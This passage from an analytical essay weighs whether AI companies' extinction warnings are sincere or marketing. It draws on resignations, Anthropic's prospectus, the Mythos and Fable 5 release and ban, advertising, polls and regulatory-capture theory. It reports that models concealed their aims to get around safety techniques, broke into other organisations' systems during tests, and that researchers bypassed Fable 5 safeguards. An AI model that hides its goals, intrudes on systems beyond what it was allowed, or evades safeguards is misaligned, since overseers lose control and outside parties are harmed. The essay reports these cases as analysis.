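Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about future systems that could improve themselves.

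Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up much less by writing his post than he would have by resigning. But he had good reasons not to write it. Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, and Hubinger, its head of alignment science, was telling the public that it did not know how to make its future products safe. Someone who invented a danger to make Anthropic look good would surely also have claimed that the company had a solution.

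Other insiders supported Coxon. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that collects the replies, reports that two more Anthropic researchers called his account "broadly accurate" and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution". Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, while a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million. Paddo attributes the difference to the replies, because nobody senior at either company said that Coxon was wrong.

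The companies said little. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets, and Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Dario Amodei then published his essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September, and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Paddo notes that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Amodei therefore gave up much less by agreeing with Coxon about the danger than he would have by accepting his remedy.

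Coxon made a financial sacrifice by leaving Anthropic. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep (vested), and that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that employees must stay for six months and that he had been there for four. TechSpot dates his move to July, which would mean he had been there for about two. On either date he left with no Anthropic shares while the company was preparing to sell stock to the public, although he could have waited for his shares to vest and then given the same warning.

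But he still held shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing to go public. If warnings of extinction push up the value of AI companies, his own warnings might have made him richer. However, he had accused OpenAI of recklessness, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to promote its shares. He also told Mills that he was worried about what competitive pressure would lead to, but that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up. Someone willing to exaggerate for effect would probably not have volunteered that.

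### The attacks on Coxon

Critics soon attacked Coxon's experience, politics and independence. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so certain "after six weeks on the job". The jibe ignored Coxon's years at OpenAI. Although Marcus thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, he complained about false claims regarding how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He suspected they came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. He also found no real evidence for a widely shared thread's claim that Coxon was a Democratic operative.

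Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Coxon did prepare the press. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes.

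In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, published two days after the resignation, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) states as fact that Coxon arranged the Journal story in advance. He only suspects that Coxon also told AI safety groups about his plan in group chats and asked them to spread the news. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI two years earlier, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, which made the events look like a skilful campaign.

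Lambert regards the "opportunistic media coordination" as normal practice. People who leave a job to warn the public want to be heard, so those who believe their warning have as much reason to call a newspaper as those who don't. Lambert also doubts that anyone involved, including Coxon, knew how widely the posts would spread. His defence of Coxon's good faith is more credible because he rejects Coxon's conclusion and considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing.

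Two weeks later, a more damaging report, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm, DEY., was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organisation. The firm's clients include many prominent AI safety campaigners, and one source added that it had booked Nate Soares of MIRI in advance for interviews that coincided with the resignation. The conservative site RedState repeated the charge in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). Pirate Wires is not neutral, since its founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for Peter Thiel's venture capital firm.

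If the report is true, Coxon misled people about who helped him, which gives them less reason to trust claims that nobody else can check, such as what executives told him in private. But the report doesn't support the theory that the warning was marketing for AI companies, because the firm's clients include people who want governments to stop those companies. Some critics accuse Coxon of a stunt for Anthropic, while others accuse him of the opposite, a campaign against the industry.

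The timing was also bad for Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its share prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. By September its bankers were discussing a valuation of up to $2 trillion. *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*, published by the trade site State of AI the day after the resignation, argues that no bank handling such a sale would want headlines saying the company had no plan for its worst danger. Companies about to list usually restrict what their staff say in public, so Hubinger's post would have been a strange choice for a planned advertisement.

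### What earlier leavers gave up

Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI is a clearer example of a costly signal than Coxon's. He worked on governance and left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and he told The New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose them all.

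Kokotajlo kept the shares in the end. Vox revealed the exit terms in May 2024, and OpenAI dropped them after an outcry. But he did not know this would happen when he refused to sign, so his decision is still good evidence of what he believed. A person might give up that much money to be free to criticise an employer on any subject, but Kokotajlo wanted to talk about the danger of AI. He put the chance that it would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

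The leaders of OpenAI's main safety team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, lost much less. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 to work out how to control superintelligence, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $1 billion by September.

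Both may have left behind unvested shares, but neither gave up a career in building AI, and both found investors or employers eager to pay for their skills. Their departures are good evidence that they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but weaker evidence that either man expected extinction, because an ambitious researcher who had lost an internal argument might have done the same.

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter that said "the world is in peril". He said he hoped to study poetry, and he didn't leave for a competitor, so he seems to have given up more than Leike did. But his letter described several connected crises, of which AI was only one, so it should not be counted as support for the extinction argument in particular. Mills also distinguishes Coxon from the safety researchers who left after years of work, particularly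 at Google, and had presumably collected their shares by then.

### Pledges to give wealth away

Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, their donations will be among the largest by the founders of a technology company. The pledge makes greed alone a less plausible explanation of their warnings, although a founder worth $10 billion would still have $2 billion left.

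The founders' pledge to give away most of their money is weak evidence of whether they fear extinction. Amodei mentioned it while discussing the danger that AI would concentrate wealth in a few hands. An effective altruist who thought extinction impossible might make the same pledge to pay for malaria nets. The founders also still have an incentive to make the company valuable, since they will have more to give away if its shares rise. And they are promising to give up the money later, whereas Kokotajlo had to decide at once.

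Anthropic as a company has also accepted losses. In an October 2026 exchange reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answered Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed ways Anthropic's conduct fell short of its principles. Amodei's own list included strict filters to block help with biological weapons, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a fund for public benefit. Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who follows the industry closely, agrees that these measures cost the company a good deal, but thinks other considerations forced it to take several of them.

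Amodei also cited the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which is the best documented of these losses. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic gave up a major customer on principle, but the principle was about what governments may do with AI, and people who have never worried about extinction could share it. The biological filters and the delay to Mythos are more closely related to the catastrophic risks Amodei warns about.

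### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its S-1 prospectus on 26 October 2026. American law holds a prospectus to a stricter standard than a blog post. Investors can sue the company and its directors if the prospectus misstates or omits something important, and anyone who deliberately lies in it may also face criminal charges.

Anthropic warned in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged that people held this concern even "within our organization". Anthropic said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, in part by concealing their aims, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are.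 It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO prospectus was unusually long. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it filled 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of Musk's SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words to list its risks, so length alone doesn't show that a company expects human extinction.

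Lawyers have a strong incentive to include every danger they can think of. Shareholders can sue if Anthropic leaves out a risk and the disaster happens, but they have little to sue about if it lists a risk and nothing happens, because they have lost no money. Leaving out extinction would have been especially unwise after Hubinger's post, which any investor could have quoted in court. Even an executive who privately thought the idea ridiculous would probably have signed the same risk disclosures.

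State of AI had predicted that the lawyers would describe the risk of extinction in terms of business losses, but they did so only in part. Many of the warnings end with harm to the company's reputation or finances, yet the lawyers still stated the threat to humanity plainly. They did not have to say how likely it was, and someone who put the chance at one in a million could accept the wording as readily as Hubinger could.

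The factual admissions are more informative than the general warnings. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, and that in one case the model had looked at an individual's personal information. It said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own. The break-ins are specific events that a court could check, and they show that the company had practical reasons to worry about losing control of its models.

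The prospectus is a sales document as well as a legal one. In a letter to investors, the founders presented Anthropic as a company created largely to help the world enjoy AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay observes that this combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways the company's main selling point. The S-1 is still evidence against the charge that Anthropic frightens the public while assuring shareholders in writing that there is nothing to fear. It does not show what the bankers told large investors in private meetings.

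### The believers who keep building

Unlike Kokotajlo and Coxon, most people at the companies who say they believe the warnings continue to build AI and keep their shares. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic after putting the chance of extinction above 10%, and Amodei, who gives a similar figure for disaster, runs the company. By Calvin's count, Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing power and spends heavily on using AI to speed up its own research. It has also dropped a promise in its safety policy to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended that change as necessary for flexibility.

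Staying at an AI company and keeping its shares is the best evidence against sincerity, because people usually try to get away from something they think has a serious chance of killing them. But a miner who expects a tunnel to collapse can save his life by refusing to go in, whereas a researcher who leaves Anthropic is in as much danger as before unless the resignation changes what the companies do. Selling shares doesn't reduce the danger either.

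How much staying counts against an executive's sincerity depends on how many true believers would leave. The invented example assumed that only 10% of believers would give up their fortunes, so keeping the money was only weak evidence against belief. If 60% would, the probability that an executive who kept his fortune believed his own warning would be about 31% instead of 53%. Yudkowsky might expect a figure closer to 60%, since he thinks nobody should build superintelligence. Someone who accepts the "better us than them" argument would expect a figure near zero, because it implies that a believer should stay and do the work carefully.

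Coxon's testimony supports the second expectation for Anthropic, since he says his colleagues stay because they fear what less careful companies would do. He also told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped them justify pushing ahead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, published on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead over competitors for alignment research. CA23 thinks the plan is deeply flawed, partly because the lead may be less than a month. But a company would have no reason to plan such a pause if its leaders thought the danger was imaginary.

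A person's private decisions would be a better test of their beliefs than whether they hold shares. Nate Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he had stopped saving for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around. That choice will leave him short of money in retirement if he is wrong, but he runs MIRI and has never claimed that building superintelligence is safe. Similar facts about the executives' private lives would be better evidence of their beliefs than another public statement.

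Many people who say AI could cause extinction keep working at AI companies. This is modest evidence that they are insincere, but much stronger evidence that even sincere belief in the danger often doesn't change what people do for a living.

### Whether staff can speak for executives

The accusation of marketing is mainly about chief executives, whose beliefs could easily differ from those of researchers like Coxon and Hubinger. Anthropic has for years recruited people who worry about extinction, and its reputation for safety helped attract Coxon. Lambert believes that many employees of the leading companies share Coxon's views, but he isn't sure they are a majority. He also finds that people at these companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement of progress, which would make them more sincere but less reliable.

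Coxon claimed to know what executives thought, but he was reporting private conversations that nobody else has confirmed in detail. Amodei's statement to CNN supports the claim in his own case. He also accepted part of Yudkowsky's argument in the private meeting of 2013, before he had a company to promote. An executive who was only pretending to believe the warnings would also have had to deceive co-founders and senior researchers who discuss the danger with him every week.

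The evidence for Altman's sincerity is weaker. Coxon spent most of his three years at OpenAI, and by his account many people there had not grasped what was at stake. Kokotajlo and Leike left because they thought the company was not taking safety seriously enough. Altman gave up nothing by publicly supporting Amodei's essay. The best private evidence that he believes in the danger is his 2015 email to Musk, but he had reason to please Musk.

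## Whether warnings of danger bring in money

A company can profit from a warning whether or not its chief executive believes it, so evidence about sincerity cannot show whether warnings pay. Prices, sales and opinion polls are better evidence. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 each announced a model they considered too dangerous to release, and each released that model or a closely related one within a year.

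### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on eight million web pages that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would publish only a much smaller version because it was worried about "malicious applications" such as fake news articles, impersonation, spam and abusive posts, none of which could cause human extinction. The announcement also acknowledged that it took a few tries to get a good sample and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write it.

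OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model beforehand. The digital rights group EFF complained about the coverage that followed, which included the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse". According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, the creator of a popular deep-learning library, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) spelled out the theory that OpenAI knew reporters like stories about dangerous AI and held the model back to get them, which made both the company and its safety work look more important. Critics had made most of the marketing argument four years before Merchant's column. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalls that many machine-learning researchers saw a deliberate attempt at hype, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved.

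OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, by which time it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so withholding it longer would have achieved little. OpenAI's original warning doesn't look much like marketing, because the company called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong, though critics could say that the danger had never been real.

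The decision brought publicity. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) observed that OpenAI had "catapulted itself into the public eye". It's much less clear that the decision brought in money. OpenAI had no product to sell, and it later gave GPT-2 away. Its February and November posts both ended with a notice that it was hiring, so it probably hoped that some of the attention would bring job applications. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. But it was only in March that OpenAI had set up a company that could accept investors, and Microsoft employed plenty of researchers who could judge OpenAI's work without relying on newspaper headlines.

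### Claude Mythos

Anthropic was in a different position in 2026 because it had a large business selling AI models. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits to spend on the model and donated another $4 million to open-source software security. It said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

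The free credits could have been a public service, a promotional offer or both. They used computing power that Anthropic might have sold, but a company that builds Mythos into its security work may keep paying for it after the credits run out. Anthropic also said, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that its "eventual goal" was to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. Willison found the risks credible and thought the delay was reasonable because it would give defenders a head start.

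Altman dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". He ran its closest competitor, which had faced the same accusation over GPT-2, and in 2023 he had offered his own fear as a reason to trust him with AI. He therefore knew a good deal about how such warnings work, but he also had a commercial reason to belittle this one. Yann LeCun questioned whether Anthropic's claim was true rather than questioning its motive. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, he called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could produce similar results.

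Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that large companies and governments were "clamoring" for access to Anthropic's Mythos because they wanted to know what they would face when attackers had similar tools. This is the best example of people wanting an AI product because it is dangerous. But they also wanted OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which outside tests suggested was just as good at the same work. Customers who want both companies' models probably want them for what they can do, though Anthropic's announcement may have made them want it sooner.

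### How well Anthropic's claims held up

Two months later, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper distinguishes finding unknown flaws in software from exploiting flaws once someone has found them, two abilities that Anthropic had claimed together.

The evidence on exploiting flaws clearly supports Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend. Some sceptics saw no difference between the two models because they looked at results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored close to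 the maximum.

It is harder to tell whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 well-known organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million worth of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. Epoch AI argues that AI was already good at finding flaws before Mythos, citing a start-up's claim that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program maintained by volunteers, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's leader saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools.

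Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". Some of its evidence came from Anthropic and from companies that had received the free credits, but the British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found that the model could exploit poorly protected systems. The institute had not yet tested it on networks with active defences. LeCun was therefore partly right about finding flaws and wrong about exploiting them. Altman could still be right about Anthropic's motive, since a company can use a true claim to frighten people into buying.

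### A release, a ban and a return

On 9 June Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of this class, on general sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). According to the caption to Nolan's article, the company had at first thought the model too dangerous to release. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, a less restricted version that only approved organisations could use. Anthropic had added filters to Fable 5 that sent requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older and weaker model.

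A critic could say that the danger had become manageable as soon as Anthropic was ready to sell the product. Anthropic could reply that it had announced in April what it was waiting for. The filters also made Fable 5 less useful, because they caught some harmless requests. Anthropic said they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions, but many users complained. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, which the company said carried "real costs for us with customers". Anthropic would have had little reason to accept these drawbacks if the danger had been only a sales pitch.

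Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, in America or abroad. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

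Anthropic now had to persuade the government that its product was not especially dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known, and said that other companies' public models could find them too. The company argued that Fable 5, with its safeguards, posed risks "comparable to the risks of existing models". This is consistent with its April warning, which was about a model without those safeguards. But Anthropic had spent two months publicly warning how dangerous the underlying model was, so it had reason to expect that officials would be nervous.

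The government restored access for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Customers regained Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, on 1 July, after more than two weeks without it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, several weaker models, including a competitor's, had found the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter to satisfy the government. The filter made Fable 5 slightly less useful because it blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

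The ban also threatened Anthropic's plans to sell shares. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government could turn off Anthropic's models at any time, which was a concern for the coming listing. The warnings did not necessarily cause the order, since officials were reacting to a particular report and already had a quarrel with Anthropic over military uses. But the warnings probably made it easier for officials to justify treating a commercial product as a threat to national security. Any estimate of what the Mythos warnings earned Anthropic should therefore include what the ban cost it.

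### Why a hacking claim is easier to sell

Anthropic's warning about Mythos was about hacking, though people often cite Mythos as proof that AI companies profit from talk of doom. A claim about hacking differs from a claim about extinction in ways that matter to a buyer.

A bank can test whether Mythos finds software flaws by running it on the bank's own software and counting them. The security company Palo Alto Networks ran a similar test and said that the leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The curl volunteers tried Mythos and were unimpressed. If most customers are also unimpressed, they will stop paying, and frightening publicity will not help for long. A warning about hacking can therefore win lasting sales if it is accurate.

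Nobody can test a claim that some future model may kill everyone, and nobody would want to buy that ability. At most, such a claim might persuade customers that the present model is clever, which they can find out more easily by trying it. Investors are in a different position because they are paying for models that do not exist yet. A critic could argue that once outsiders confirm what a company says about hacking, investors may take its larger claims about superintelligence more seriously and pay more for its shares. That is plausible, but the confirmed ability would impress investors even if the company had never mentioned extinction.

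Anthropic's prices also suggest that its customers pay for ability rather than danger. Companies charge for AI models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 for every million tokens a customer puts in and $50 for every million the model writes. That is twice the price of the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Customers will evidently pay a lot for a more capable model, but the organisations with access to the more dangerous version pay no more than everyone else.

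Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much as either. Anthropic may have been charging extra for exclusivity, in which case the restriction raised the model's value. The model may also have been expensive to run, or the company may have wanted to limit demand while computing power was short. Anthropic cut the price as it widened access, so it presumably expected to earn more from a cheaper model with a mass market than from an exclusive one with an alarming reputation.

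### What companies pay to say

A company's television commercials are a better guide than its executives' interviews to what its marketing department thinks will sell. A commercial costs a great deal and contains only what the company wants people to hear, whereas executives give interviews for free and reporters choose which remarks to print.

Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials from recent years and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. In his examples, AI organises a book club and helps with a child's fan letter and a eulogy. He thinks advertisers have to make an artificial product seem authentic enough for such personal occasions, particularly when much of the public dislikes it. The themes he reports are almost the opposite of fear. A company that thought fear attracted the public would surely have tried it in at least a few of its commercials.

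Google took the same reassuring approach at the 2026 Super Bowl, where advertising time is among the most expensive in the world. In its commercial, a mother uses AI to show her child how their future home would look with their belongings in it. The Wisconsin School of Business quoted a commentator who said this was clever because Americans are more anxious about AI than anyone else. In this view, public fear makes AI harder to advertise.

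Advertisers may have good reason to be careful about mentioning AI. EnterpriseAM reports an experiment at Washington State University in which people read marketing copy for products including expensive electronics, medical devices and financial services. They reacted worse to copy that mentioned AI because they had less emotional trust in the product. The experiment tested the word "AI" in copy for other goods, and did not test chatbots or warnings of extinction. But if mentioning AI puts some buyers off, mentioning human extinction seems unlikely to attract them.

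Anthropic aimed its announcement of Fable 5 at businesses and combined the two approaches. It opened with what Fable 5 could do, saying that the payments company Stripe had used the model to finish in a day a job that would have taken a team more than two months. It then described the dangers at length, but these were cyberattacks, biological weapons and competitors copying its models, all of which give businesses a reason to care about Anthropic's safeguards. Commercials and product announcements are stronger evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction sell chatbots than against the idea that such warnings sell shares.

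### What the public thinks of the companies

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 brought the warnings to a far larger audience than usual. If the warnings work as advertising, people who hear them should come to admire the companies, or at least trust the executives who seem most concerned.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, and only 3% trusted them a lot. These figures suggest that warning of danger has not convinced the public that these leaders are the responsible people to build AI. However, the question covered the leaders of AI companies as a group, so the public may trust Amodei more than the rest. A company can also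 do well if a few rich customers trust it.

Other polls that autumn found public support for restraining the companies. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that most wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) puts the share who think so at 64%, citing an AP-NORC poll published in October. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. A company that wanted to raise money quickly and build without interference would not have wanted this response.

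The distrust predates the September warnings. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, describes a Pew Research Center survey from June in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. He blames the industry's "fearmongering" and its leaders' out-of-touch remarks. But in the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, and people who fear unemployment can dislike AI without hearing about extinction. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The September warnings therefore seem to have had little effect on how people expected AI to affect their own lives.

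Disliking an industry doesn't stop people from buying its products either. Anthropic said in June that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and many of them must have been worried about AI. The polls show that the warnings haven't made the companies popular, but they can't show whether anyone started or cancelled a subscription.

### Experiments on fear

Two recent studies bear on whether a warning would make people value AI more than a plain boast.

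Researchers at Harvard surveyed the audience before and after a public event about the danger of AI. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the existential risk from unrestrained AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject changed their minds the most. Talk of extinction can therefore persuade people, at least briefly. But these people had chosen to attend, and their initial median estimate was ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The study measured belief, and people who come to see AI as more dangerous might as easily boycott an AI company as invest in it.

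*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) mainly studied language that makes AI sound human, which had only modest effects. To check that a single reading could change opinions at all, the researchers also gave some participants a text that warned explicitly about the dangers of AI. They asked about matters such as losing control of AI, jobs and whether safety testing works. A similar study could test the marketing theory by also having participants bid for a subscription or divide money between the shares of two companies, one of which had given a warning.

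### Investment that rises with the warnings

Critics who think the warnings bring in money usually point to the companies' valuations. Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion in May 2026, the month after it announced Mythos, and by September, when Coxon resigned, its bankers were discussing up to twice as much. The warnings and the valuations have risen together, but sharp improvements in AI could explain both, since they alarm people who fear the technology and make investors more eager to put money into it.

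Suppose a company trains ten models, four of which are large advances, and publishes a warning with only those four. Investors ignore the warnings and put in $10 billion after each large advance and $2 billion after each of the other models. Anyone who compared the dates would find that the company raised five times as much money per model when it gave a warning, even though the warnings had no effect on investment.

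Investment can also cause warnings. A company with more money can train a more powerful model, which gives its researchers more to worry about. Journalists also pay more attention to a resignation from a company worth a trillion dollars than to one from a small start-up.

Cases that involve an advance or a warning, but not both, can separate these explanations. ChatGPT is a fair example of an advance without a warning. OpenAI released it in November 2022 as a free research preview, without announcing that it was too dangerous for the public, and its popularity set off the investment boom. Nvidia is another example, since its value rose about eightfold in two years under a chief executive who ridicules the warnings. Investors plainly don't need to hear about extinction to pay enormous prices for AI, though they might pay a little more after hearing about it.

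Coxon's resignation was a warning with no new model announced alongside it, but its effect on Anthropic's value is hard to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI were both still private companies, so there was no daily share price to check, and their valuations come from funding rounds months apart. Between May and September, Anthropic had also released Fable 5, lost it to the government and got it back, so nobody could say how much of any change in its valuation was due to Coxon. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and are publicly traded, but they are so large that a change in Anthropic's prospects would be hard to detect in their share prices.

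Once a company's shares trade publicly, an analyst can compare how their price changes in the hours around a warning with how the share prices of similar companies change. If warnings attract investors, the company's shares should rise more than the others. A fall would be harder to interpret, because investors might be worried about extinction, new laws, or a company whose own staff say it has no plan.

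## Whether the warnings won the companies favourable rules

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction, Sam Altman asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Companies seldom ask for a regulator that could shut them down, and critics suspected that OpenAI wanted rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. They accused it of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to serve their own interests.

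The accusation is that large companies benefit from strict rules because their competitors find the rules harder to meet. A safety audit may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion loses 0.05% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million loses half. Developers of open models have a further problem because they publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and so cannot control what people do with a model or take it back. Frightened voters and legislators will accept stricter rules, so a large company with closed models could profit from talk of extinction even if it sold no more subscriptions.

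Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the critics some support that spring. He said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly, because powerful AI would be too dangerous to give away. But he admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" for secrecy as competition was (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle published the theory behind this suspicion in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Earlier, while reviewing proposed regulations for the government, he had been surprised that some businesses were afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their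 legal competitors had to close for the day.

The two groups want different things, which shows in the details of a law. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, points out that bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but never a ban on drinking it. His best example is an American clean air law of 1977, which made every new coal-fired power station install expensive scrubbers even if it burned clean coal. Environmentalists were pleased, and so were the producers of dirty coal, because their competitors had lost their main advantage. Yandle suggests looking for rules that are stricter for newcomers or that exempt existing firms.

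The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He calls people who fear extinction the Baptists and accepts that they are sincere: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open models. He argues that the bootleggers usually win. He cites the financial crisis of 2008, after which reformers wanted to break up the largest banks, but the banks shaped the resulting law and grew larger.

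This theory depends on some people sincerely believing in the danger, so evidence of Dario Amodei's sincerity cannot refute it. The theory could be true even if the danger is real. Andreessen thinks the danger is imaginary, but he argues for that separately.

### The accusers and their interests

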